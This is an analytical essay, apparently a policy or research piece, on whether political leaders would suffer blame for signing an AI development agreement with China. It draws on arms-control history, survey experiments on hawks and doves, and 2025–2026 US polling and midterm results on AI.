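The Soviet biological weapons programme is a clear example of misplaced trust. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they had little military use. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned them for every member but had no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme, largely through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer and employed tens of thousands of people.

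In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Washington suspected a treaty violation, but American scientists disagreed about the evidence for more than a decade. The biologist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's part in the outbreak. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) settled the scientific question by showing that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

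No Western leader appears to have suffered politically for signing the treaty. Nixon had resigned over Watergate in 1974, long before the truth about the Soviet program came out. The Soviet Union never used the weapons against the West, and the United States had given up its own before the treaty existed, so voters had suffered little harm. Reagan's officials cited Sverdlovsk as evidence that Moscow had cheated, but they blamed the Soviet Union, not the leaders who had signed. A secret AI project might also stay hidden for years, but if a rival then revealed a much stronger system, it would cause far more alarm.

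### Are the famous cases typical?

Research on threat inflation grew quickly after the invasion of Iraq. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear*, define it as elites' attempts to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, identifies it by claims that go beyond what disinterested experts find plausible, consistently worst-case assertions, double standards for evidence, and circular logic. He argues that the Bush administration controlled the intelligence and the framing of the debate, while the press and the opposition failed to challenge it.

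These studies explain how threats come to be inflated but cannot show how often this happens, because they cover only threats that were inflated. Lists of surprise attacks have a similar problem, and estimates that turned out to be right rarely lead to a book or an inquiry.

Counting every forecast in a series avoids this problem. Garthoff, drawing on an internal CIA review, reports that every annual estimate between 1974 and 1986 overstated how fast Soviet strategic forces would modernise. Of 17 weapon systems, the agencies overestimated the initial deployment of ten and underestimated that of one. If the two errors had been equally likely, at least ten of 11 would have been overestimates only about 0.6% of the time, though the errors shared assumptions and so were not independent. The forecasts Wohlstetter studied from the decade before were just as heavily skewed towards underestimates.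 In each period, American analysts' errors about weapon numbers were mostly in one direction, but that direction changed, usually after an embarrassment.

*Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 ordinary forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them accurate on the whole. The analysts' main fault was too little confidence in their forecasts. This is evidence against the idea that intelligence analysis generally fails, but it does not show whether analysts lean toward suspicion when they judge an enemy.

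The record on intentions, which matter most for q, leans more clearly toward excessive suspicion. In November 1950 a National Intelligence Estimate warned that Soviet leaders might deliberately provoke a general war by 1954. Garthoff found no evidence that they ever believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. Soviet intelligence made a similar mistake in the early 1980s, going on alert for an American surprise attack that nobody was planning. The main exception is Cuba in 1962, when American intelligence agencies unanimously judged that Moscow probably would not place long-range missiles there. Intentions are also harder to check than numbers of launchers, because a government deterred by American strength looks the same afterwards as one that never meant to attack.

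### What drew the blame

Sorting the cases by the harm that people could see explains more of the blame than sorting them by the type of mistake.

| Case | Mistake | Visible deaths | When the public learned | Did leaders or officials lose office? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber and missile gaps | Overrated | None | Within about four years | No |
| Missile forecasts of the 1960s | Underrated | None | As the missiles appeared | No |
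| Team B | Overrated | None | After about seven years | No |
| Soviet biological weapons | Trusted a cheat | None in the West | 17 years after the treaty took effect | No |
| Israel, 1973 | Underrated | 2,656 Israelis | At once | Yes |
| Iraq | Overrated | Thousands of American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqis | Within about 18 months | Yes, but the president won re-election |

Many people died in only two of the cases, one where a government underrated its rival and one where a government overrated it, so the record cannot show which mistake voters punish more when the harm is equal. Meir resigned within six months of the war and Bush won his next election, which seems to fit blame asymmetry. But relative to population, Israel's losses were about 200 times as large as America's had been by November 2004.

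The cases do suggest that voters notice the harm from underrating a rival more often than the harm from overrating one. Overrating a rival usually wastes money, as it did in the 1950s and 1970s, and the public seldom traces the waste back to an estimate. After a surprise attack, the public can easily see that the government misjudged the threat. Eisenhower's experience also shows that a leader can suffer politically for appearing too calm long before anyone knows who was right.

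The Agranat Commission's terms of reference are an example of how unevenly governments look for their mistakes. The commission examined the warnings before the 1973 war and the army's readiness, but no commission investigated whether Israel had missed a chance to avoid the war. In February 1971 President Anwar Sadat of Egypt had offered a partial settlement over the Suez Canal and said he was willing to make peace, and Golda Meir's government had not taken up the offer on his terms. Historians still argue about whether Sadat would have kept his word.

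## Do voters punish leaders who make agreements with an enemy?

The historical cases differed in too many ways to show how much trusting an enemy hurts a leader politically. Political scientists can isolate this effect with a survey experiment. They give people an invented story about a leader, change one detail at random, and compare how many people approve of the leader in each version. This measures what people think of an imaginary president a few minutes after reading about him, not how they would vote.

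Politicians seem to care about such opinions. In 2020 Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo published an experiment on members of the Israeli parliament. The members were more willing to use military force when the public favoured it, and they thought that defying the public would do them serious political harm.

### The price of backing down

An audience cost is the domestic penalty a leader suffers for backing down from a public commitment or threat. James Fearon developed the idea in 1994 to explain why governments in a crisis sometimes believe each other's threats. In his model, each of two governments can attack, back down, or hold firm while the crisis grows. The longer a leader holds firm in public, the larger the domestic penalty for giving in. Leaders whom voters can remove have more to lose by bluffing, so a rival has more reason to take their threats seriously.

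Tomz tested for this penalty in 2007 by telling Americans about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the president stays out from the start. In another, the president threatens to push the invaders back and then does nothing. Respondents approved less of the second president, although neither stopped the invasion.

Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger pointed out in 2016 that people might dislike the second president for making the threat at all, as well as for breaking his word. They added a version in which the president carries out the threat, to measure each reaction separately. The public penalised both belligerence and inconsistency, and the balance depended on who the leader's supporters were. Earlier experiments had therefore probably overestimated how much people mind a broken threat.

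A president who has vowed to beat China in AI would face an audience cost for accepting a limit later, but some voters would already have disliked the vow. Trager and Vavreck, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found that presidents can raise their own audience costs so high before a war that fighting and losing becomes politically safer than backing down. By analogy, a leader who has promised often enough to win the AI race might keep racing even after privately concluding that racing is a mistake. Trager and Vavreck also found that a concession from the foreign state brought more approval than any other outcome. A president would therefore find an AI agreement politically easier to accept if it could be presented as a concession by Beijing.

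### Why voters trust a hawk who makes peace

The hawk's advantage is the greater freedom that leaders with tough reputations have at home to make peace with an enemy. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who built his career on opposing communism before he visited China in 1972. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) gives the usual explanation. Leaders have secret intelligence and expert advisers, so they know more about the rival than voters do. A dove likes agreements and might sign one even with an untrustworthy rival, so voters learn little from the signature. A hawk dislikes agreements, so voters infer that a hawk who signs must have seen good evidence that the rival can be trusted.

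Suppose voters think there is a 60% chance the rival would cheat. They expect a dove to sign 95% of the time if the rival is honest and 60% of the time if it would cheat. They expect a hawk to sign 50% and 5% of the time, respectively. When voters learn that the leader has signed, they should revise their 60% estimate as follows.

| Leader who signs | Voters' estimate of cheating before | Voters' estimate of cheating after |
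|---|---|---|
| Dove | 60% | 49% |
| Hawk | 60% | 13% |

If the voters' threshold is 40%, as in the draft agreement, they will support the hawk's agreement and oppose the dove's, even though the texts are identical. By the same logic, a dove's refusal is more persuasive than a hawk's, because voters expect a hawk to refuse anyway.

The advantage mostly disappears if voters suspect that the hawk has another motive, such as a summit before an election. If they think the hawk would sign with a cheat 30% of the time instead of 5%, their estimate of cheating falls only to 47%. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz note in *The Ratification Premium* that the labels "hawk" and "dove" would stop meaning anything if leaders regularly acted against type. A hawk may therefore not be able to use this kind of credibility often.

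Kenneth Schultz's model in *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005) gives more weight to what voters learn about the leader. Voters use an overture to an enemy, which may fail, to judge whether the leader is an extremist. Making one moves a hawk toward the middle, where the voters who decide elections are, but it confirms those voters' fear that a dove is an extremist. This gives doves a reason to act tougher than they would like.

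### What the experiments found

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested both explanations. In April and May 2017 they surveyed 1,200 American adults about an imaginary president in 2027, whom they randomly described as a hawk or a dove and as a Republican or a Democrat. The president faced a tense dispute with China in the Arctic. Half of the participants read that he had withdrawn American troops and cancelled military exercises there, and the rest read that he had kept the existing policy.

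Mattes and Weeks reported in Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020) that withdrawing raised disapproval of a dove by about 35 percentage points and of a hawk by 12, an advantage of about 23 points for the hawk. Participants were more confident that a hawk's withdrawal served the national interest and more likely to see him as a moderate, which supports both explanations.

The participants learned what China did next. When China took advantage of the withdrawal, they disapproved of both presidents, but more strongly of the dove. When China responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval, but the dove still had less approval than if he had done nothing.

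That finding changes the earlier calculation, which used invented blame shares and assumed that voters blame a leader only if the rival cheats. Under that assumption, a leader who cared only about blame would sign if the chance of cheating was below 18%. If voters also impose a fixed penalty for signing, whatever the rival does, a penalty of 4 points lowers the threshold to 12%, and a penalty of 12 points lowers it to zero. Mattes and Weeks found roughly this threefold difference between hawks and doves, so a blame-averse hawk might sign with a rival that looked honest, while a blame-averse dove never would.

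A leader's sex may have a similar effect. Schwartz (2021) found that women leaders who seek peace with an enemy face a penalty like the one doves face, because women are stereotyped as weak on national security.

Voters also reward toughness when no enemy is offering anything. Friedman (2022), in *Issue Image Tradeoffs*, analysed American election surveys and found that hawkish candidates did better than voters' own policy preferences would predict, because voters saw them as stronger leaders, though not as more decent or compassionate ones. Many Americans also like to think of themselves as tough. A 2026 YouGov poll found that 45% of Americans leaned towards the view that military force should be used rarely, while 14% favoured using it frequently. When the question labelled the first view "dove", only 38% chose it.

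Evidence from real leaders suggests otherwise. *The Dove's Advantage*, by Gillespie, compared the approval ratings of 128 leaders in 31 countries between 1975 and 2018 and found no hawk's advantage. Leaders of every ideology became more popular as they compromised more in foreign policy. But real leaders choose when to compromise. Goldfien cites research suggesting that dovish leaders reach out to rivals when they are comfortably ahead in the polls, so the data will not show the approval they might have lost at a riskier time. Gillespie's result still suggests that voters who punish conciliation in a fictional scenario may not punish it much in real life.

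The public response to the agreement that prompted Mattes and Weeks's article is hard to interpret. The Trump administration signed it with the Taliban in February 2020, and Good Authority predicted that Trump would suffer less than a dovish president if it collapsed. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, when Joe Biden was president and the last American troops were still leaving. Biden's approval fell below 50% that month and stayed there, although a new wave of Covid-19 was also hurting him. Voters seem to have blamed Biden, who was in office when the harm became visible, more than Trump, whose administration had signed the agreement.

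### What a dove has to pay

According to *The Ratification Premium* (2018), a dovish president who wants an arms control treaty can close the credibility gap by winning the endorsement of well-informed legislators. If a senator known to distrust Moscow supports a treaty, voters can draw the same conclusion about it as they would if a hawkish president had proposed it. Such senators can ask for something in return, often more military spending. The ratification premium is this extra concession, which hawkish presidents mostly don't have to make.

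President Barack Obama's New START treaty with Russia shows what a leader may have to concede at home to get an agreement with an enemy approved. An American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so Obama needed Republican votes. His administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain nuclear weapons, and in December 2010 the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26.

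For an AI agreement, the premium might be tighter chip controls or a larger military AI budget. If the country needed these measures anyway, the nation loses nothing by adopting them. If they are wasteful or alarm the rival, they make the agreement less attractive. If the premium lowers the nation's payoff by 10 points whether or not the rival cheats, then in the draft agreement R falls from 40 to 30, C rises from 60 to 70, and the national threshold drops from 40% to 30%.

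Hawkish leaders cannot be sure of support for such agreements either. Before the 2018 summit between Trump and Kim Jong Un, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argued in *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making peace* that American domestic politics had become more complicated since Nixon's time. Trager and Vavreck found that presidents gain by acting against their party's reputation, while party leaders in Congress gain by acting in line with it. A hawkish president who signed an AI agreement could therefore face resistance from legislators in his own party, who would still benefit from sounding tough.

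### How the rival sees the same leader

An agreement also needs a willing rival, and the reputation that reassures voters at home can alarm people on the other side. In 2021, two experiments with about 4,600 Americans reversed Mattes and Weeks's original scenario. A Russian president closed military bases in the Arctic, and participants said whether the United States should close some of its own.

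When the United States was the stronger power in the region and Russia closed one of its seven bases, about 30% of participants wanted to reciprocate if the Russian leader was known as a hawk. Support was 16 points higher if he was known as a dove, and participants were 31 points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace. When Russia was the stronger power and closed one of nine bases, few wanted to reciprocate, and the leader's reputation made almost no difference. Support rose from 18% to 44% if Russia instead closed seven of the nine, which gave the United States the upper hand. Larger gestures did not significantly narrow the gap between hawks and doves in either experiment.

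All the participants in these experiments were American, so the results don't show how the Chinese public would react to an American hawk. They do suggest that the country that is behind in AI will respond to a small gesture with suspicion, whoever makes it.

Doves may have another advantage abroad. *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* argues that a dove with a hawkish opposition at home can get better terms, because a foreign rival would rather make concessions now than face a hawkish successor. Beijing would therefore have reason to offer a dovish American president better terms shortly before an election, unless it expected the successor to tear up the agreement.

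Goldfien asks what happens when one of the leaders faces no real election, as in most rivalries. To make peace, a leader must want it and be able to win support for it at home. Hawks are better at winning support, and doves want peace more. Where voters can remove the leader, the ability to win support matters most, so hawks do better. Where they cannot, a dove can act on a preference for cooperation. Powerful insiders may constrain an autocrat, but they usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge an agreement without relying on the leader's reputation.

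Goldfien's two cases fit this pattern. Ronald Reagan, a hawk, ended the Cold War with Mikhail Gorbachev, a dove who faced little electoral pressure. Menachem Begin, the hawkish Israeli prime minister, made peace with Anwar Sadat, whom Goldfien also classes as an unaccountable dove. In both, the autocrat valued a partner who could win support at home, and the elected leader valued one who sincerely wanted a deal. Because the two cases are successes, they cannot show that other pairings fail, and Goldfien chose them partly because earlier scholars had already studied them. Applied to AI, the theory favours a hawkish American president and a Chinese leader who wants restraint, and implies that the Chinese leader's own views matter more than his public's. In a 2019 follow-up survey of 1,455 people, described in Good Authority, Americans trusted a reconciliation less when the foreign leader was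 a hawk.

### When one side has already made a concession

In the 2017 Arctic experiment, a president gave something up unprompted. Agreements usually involve an exchange, and two experiments on the US-China trade war tested this. In April and May 2023, researchers surveyed 1,913 Americans and 1,601 Chinese about a future trade war that was costly to both countries. One country cut its tariffs on $100 billion of the other's goods. The other then cut tariffs on $150 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion of goods, or did nothing. Participants said whether they approved of how their own country handled the situation.

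| Size of the second country's cut | US went first: Americans approving | US went first: Chinese approving | China went first: Americans approving | China went first: Chinese approving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 77% | 79% | 67% | 76% |
| $100 billion | 79% | 77% | 72% | 76% |
| $50 billion | 63% | 84% | 69% | 67% |
| Nothing | 60% | 70% | 45% | 63% |

People disliked seeing their country's concession go unreturned. Approval among Americans was 19 points lower when China did nothing in response than when it matched the American cut. The equivalent drop in China was 13 points. A half-sized response was hardly better than none. This is a bad sign for AI, where concessions can't be compared in a common unit like the dollar and critics could call almost any Chinese response a half-measure.

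But Americans disliked refusing a Chinese concession at least as much. Approval was 27 points lower when the United States did nothing than when it matched China's cut, and fewer than half approved of the refusal. When the United States made a concession and got nothing in return, 60% approved. This is the opposite of what blame asymmetry predicts. In China, refusing lowered approval by 7 points, which could be due to chance, so the Chinese results lean in the predicted direction.

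The comparison with AI has limits. An unreturned tariff cut is a disappointment, while a secret betrayal on AI could threaten the country's safety. The participants also knew exactly what the other side had done, which voters seldom learn after a needless race. Voters could see the mistake far more easily if Washington ignored a limited public concession on AI from Beijing than if it refused a private draft agreement.

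Voters also care which country gains more. In another experiment, in August 2018, 850 Americans were asked about removing import limits, a policy that would benefit both countries. Telling them that the other country would gain more lowered support by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale if that country was China, and by 0.29 if it was unnamed. Gottfried and Trager likewise found in *A Preference for War* that voters often prefer an even split of whatever is in dispute and will take risks to avoid a worse one. Aggressive language from the foreign leader made compromise less valuable to the president at home. An AI agreement that froze an American lead would appeal to Americans but might strike Chinese citizens as unfair because it would keep China behind.

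### Can Chinese leaders back down?

Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections, but the government watches public opinion closely. It reportedly employs more than two million people to monitor public sentiment, and Xi has told officials that the Communist Party's survival depends on public support. In 2018 the government asked the public how to answer Trump's tariff threats, then cited public opinion to justify retaliating.

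The Chinese government partly created this constraint itself. Jessica Chen Weiss and Jeremy Wallace argued in 2021 that Beijing had made concessions politically harder at home by presenting the trade war as another national struggle, like the Opium War and the Korean War. A government with this much influence over the news can also make concessions easier. In *Can China Back Down?*, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston used survey experiments in China to study how a leader could retreat from a military crisis despite popular opposition. The results suggested that the public was more likely to accept a retreat when the leader appealed to China's peaceful identity, pointed to the economic cost of fighting or accepted mediation by the United Nations.

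Chinese opinion may also be less hawkish than it looks online. The Wilson Center's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* defines hawkishness as pessimism about cooperation rather than dislike of the United States. In the surveys it reports, the public was cautiously optimistic, expecting more rivalry but remaining open to diplomacy. People were less emotional than Chinese media and internet posts suggest, and foreign criticism rarely changed their views of relations with Washington. The trade war experiment is consistent with this, as at least 63% of Chinese participants approved of their country's conduct in every version. But Chinese participants may be reluctant to criticise their government, so the high approval is weaker evidence than the differences in approval between versions.

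### How large is the penalty?

The largest penalty in these experiments, about 35 points, fell on a dovish American president who withdrew troops without getting anything first. A hawk who did the same lost about a third as much. Voters in both countries approved of leaders who responded to a concession the rival had already made. An AI limit that both governments accepted on the same day would fall somewhere between conceding first and responding to a concession, and nobody has measured that case.

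In a real election the effect would be smaller than 35 points, because voters would also consider prices, crime and the other candidate, but it could still matter in a close race. A dovish president can reduce it, for example by winning the support of well-known hawks, getting Beijing to take a visible first step, or negotiating terms that look even. A hawkish president needs these measures less, but only if voters believe that the evidence about China was the reason for signing.

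## What do voters want from their leaders on AI and China?

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, and most also want the United States to compete with China. It is harder to tell whether they would punish a president for signing an AI agreement with Beijing, because pollsters have mostly asked about American rules for American companies.

The argument from blame depends on what voters want. The burden-of-proof rule in Ashworth and Shotts's model protects a leader who makes the popular choice, whether that is racing or signing the agreement. If the agreement is popular, a leader who signs it loses office only if the rival cheats and voters find out, while a leader who races keeps office only if voters learn that the rival would have cheated. Even if voters always learn the truth, signing is safer for the leader whenever they put q, the chance of cheating, below 50%. In the draft agreement,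 signing served the country only when q was below 40%, so a popular agreement could tempt a leader to sign when the risk of cheating is too high.

### What Americans have told pollsters

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, and Republicans were more likely to say so than Democrats.

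Other pollsters have found more enthusiasm for American leadership in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a spring 2025 survey that asked 2,000 people how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, on a scale from 0 to 10. Of these, 37% gave a 10, and 72% gave at least a 6. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* reports that only 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed on 22–28 June 2026 called American leadership extremely or very important.

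Much of the gap between RAND's 72% and Pew's 43% comes from which answers each organisation counted. Pew's figure leaves out the 34% of respondents who called American leadership somewhat important, and including them brings it to 77%. If RAND had counted only scores of 8 or more, its figure would have been about 57%. Americans may also have cared less about the lead by 2026, but comparing two surveys with different scales cannot establish that.

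Pew also asked which country was more advanced, and 36% of respondents said China, 12% said the United States, and 33% were not sure. ChinaTalk, by contrast, estimated that China was behind. Voters who believe that China leads might see a joint pause as keeping their country in second place, or as the only way to stop China pulling further ahead. Either way, a president who defended an agreement as preserving the American lead would have to persuade many voters that the United States was ahead.

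Opinion also differs by party and age. Leadership was extremely or very important to 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, and to 56% of people aged 65 or older but 26% of those under 30.

### What people will give up

None of those questions mentioned a trade-off, but some polls have. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

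An Arabic-language report on the same survey, elbalad.news' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, adds that 81% put safety before staying ahead in innovation, while 69% thought it important to keep competing with China on AI. The two shares add up to 150%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least half of them held both views rather than falling into opposing camps.

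Change Research, an American polling firm, asked 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April 2026 about a trade-off between regulating AI and staying ahead of China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, but by a smaller margin than other voters. The firm's March 2025 survey had found majority support for stricter rules in every party, and a majority of voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

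A Politico survey of 2,064 adults on 13–15 September 2026 produced a closer result. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% favored a pause to reduce the risks and 31% favored continuing. Grouped by 2024 vote, respondents on the right favored a pause by 44% to 40%, and those on the left by 58% to 28%.

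| Poll | Cost stated in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | None | 72% rated US leadership at least 6 out of 10 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | None | 43% called US leadership extremely or very important |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | None | About 80% rated human control highly important, and slightly under half competing with China |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Slower development | 86% supported independent safety standards |
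| Change Research, April 2026 | Possibly losing the lead to China | A majority supported stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 | Possibly falling behind | Respondents split on slowing down |

The polls therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. People support both leading in AI and adopting safeguards when they don't have to give up one for the other. When they have to choose, more of them choose safeguards, though the margin seems to shrink when safeguards would mean falling to second place instead of only a delay. The pattern in the table is rough because the questions also differed in other ways. For example, a pause is a harsher policy than a safety standard.

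The wording of the cautious option also matters. TIME reported that in a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower development, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over being the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which a hawk could support. In the same poll, 63% wanted to ban exports of powerful models to potential adversaries such as China.

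Voters in the Change Research poll accepted rules that bound only their own country. They should like an agreement better because it would bind China too, but the chance that China would cheat should make it harder to accept. If voters share the aversion to betrayal that Bohnet and Zeckhauser found, they may tolerate falling behind because of their own country's caution but not because Beijing fooled their president.

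### Do voters blame Trump for racing?

Trump has opposed slowing AI, arguing that China would gain, and only 31% of adults in the AP-NORC survey approved of how he was handling AI. This is weak evidence that voters penalize leaders for racing, because most of his critics on AI probably disapproved of him anyway. His overall approval that month was 34% in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026).

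Neither party has a settled reputation on AI. A New York Times/Siena poll in September 2026 gave Republicans a small edge (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac found registered voters favouring Democrats by 42% to 29%. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when voters volunteered it, as 13% did, so part of the Democratic lead may have come from voters who picked a party only because the question didn't offer a neutral option.

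These polls also don't measure what voters infer about a leader's character. A president could hold the popular position on AI safety and still look weak for negotiating with Beijing over it. The hawk's advantage implies that a dove would face this problem more than a hawk.

### Experiments on messages and treaties

The earliest relevant experiment is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by GovAI, an AI governance research group. The researchers told every respondent that analysts believed a US-China AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles. The first quoted a senior National Security Council official on staying ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that the race would lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of everyone.

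Respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. One favoured spending more on military AI even if that made the arms race worse. The other favoured working hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

Only the Musk article changed opinion noticeably, lowering agreement with military spending by 27%. The article about staying ahead had little effect, perhaps because everyone had already read about an arms race. The Hawking article also had little effect, which casts doubt on the view that the danger of war itself persuaded people. The messenger may have mattered, or one of several comparisons may have come out large by chance. The experiment is also old, and its respondents knew far less about AI than voters do now.

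The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation came closer to testing an actual treaty when it surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025 about banning lethal autonomous weapons, which use AI to fire without human control. Respondents read a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, which experts from both sides had checked. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 60–64% found the arguments against a ban convincing, including the argument that it could give an advantage to enemies who used the weapons. Even so, 74% favoured a treaty enforced by an international agency, down from 81% in 2024. Support was 75% among Republicans and 77% among Democrats.

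This is the best evidence that Americans will support limits on military AI after hearing that an enemy might exploit them. But the survey's respondents had volunteered for online panels, and a real campaign against a treaty would not give the other side equal space. The proposal also named no rival, and the survey did not describe anyone cheating.

The widest comparison comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 adults in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and asked them to pick one from each pair. To isolate the effect of each feature, they randomly varied whether the proposals put innovation or safety first, whether government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Across all seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety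 first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, about four times the effect of either other feature.

Brazilians, Germans, Indians, South Africans and Britons preferred international rules to national ones. In the two leading AI powers, Americans showed no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The Chinese preference for safety was also too small to be statistically significant. A Chinese leader who signed an agreement might therefore get less credit for it at home than an American one would, though neither would be defying strong public opinion. Highly educated, high-income people in professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else, which matters if leaders listen mainly to them.

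No published experiment appears to have measured approval of a leader who signs an AI agreement with China, with or without verification, or whose agreement China then breaks. Lundgren and Tallberg tested rules without a leader or a named partner, and the Maryland survey covered a treaty that no one had yet broken. An experiment could randomise whether inspectors would check the agreement and whether China kept it, and compare a hawkish president with a dovish one. For now, Mattes and Weeks's Arctic experiment is the closest evidence, although it tested a one-sided concession.

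### The November 2026 midterms

Voters had their first chance to act on these opinions in the congressional elections of 3 November 2026, which Democrats won decisively. AI industry money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers included the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light regulation. Public First, whose donors included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted stricter rules.

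NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a republished Bloomberg story, puts Public First's spending above $63 million and Leading the Future's at $54 million or more. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because many of its candidates held safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

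*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI committees had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. Much of the committees' money came from the cryptocurrency industry, so the tally is a poor measure of opinion on AI alone. Two pro-AI committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). But Republicans were losing in many places for many reasons, so her defeat does not show that AI decided the race.

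The candidate most plausibly hurt by favouring restraint was Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who lost a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan in June. Sledge counted $21.3 million in spending by the two networks for and against him. Bloomberg reported slightly more, with $8 million from Leading the Future to defeat him and $15 million from Public First to support him. Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, so money alone does not explain his loss, and one primary is not enough to separate the effect of his views on AI from that of everything else voters knew about him.

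Two other politicians who wrote AI laws, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, won seats in the House. Their laws are among the broadest state AI laws. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, but he publicly backed state regulations that its funders opposed. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser who now works for a progressive advocacy group, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue more than they feared pro-AI spending. He has an interest in saying so, but the results give him some support. Fear of blame may now push politicians toward restraint, at least on domestic rules.

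These contests did not test voters' views on an agreement with China. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, the groups mainly disagreed over whether one national system of AI rules should override state laws. Bloomberg's account of the campaign mentions no candidate attacked as soft on China over AI, although it focuses on money and gives few details of the advertisements. A candidate who had promised to negotiate a joint pause with Beijing would have provided a much better test, and opponents would have had good reason to use the China argument against that candidate.

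### Votes on data centres

The clearest votes on AI were about data centres. Bloomberg reported that 43 cities voted to restrict them, and Senator Bernie Sanders said that only one of 47 local measures went in favour of building them, according to UA.News' *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency*. In Texas and Ohio, Democrats who campaigned on unease about data centres defeated Republican incumbents.

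These votes are not evidence of support for an agreement with China. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that 85% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 55% of Republicans in Quinnipiac's survey opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Tim Malloy, a Quinnipiac analyst, attributed this to worries about noise, energy and the environment. A voter with these worries could still want the country to build data centres elsewhere and use them to beat China. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, citing WIRED, reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. That figure is also hard to interpret, because the question combined the two subjects.

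Local opposition could even make an agreement with China harder to reach. A town that votes against a data centre slows only the American side. If enough towns did this, the United States would give up part of its lead without getting a Chinese concession in return, and Chinese negotiators would have less reason to offer one. Sanders also said he planned legislation to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Such a law would have the same drawback if the United States acted alone.

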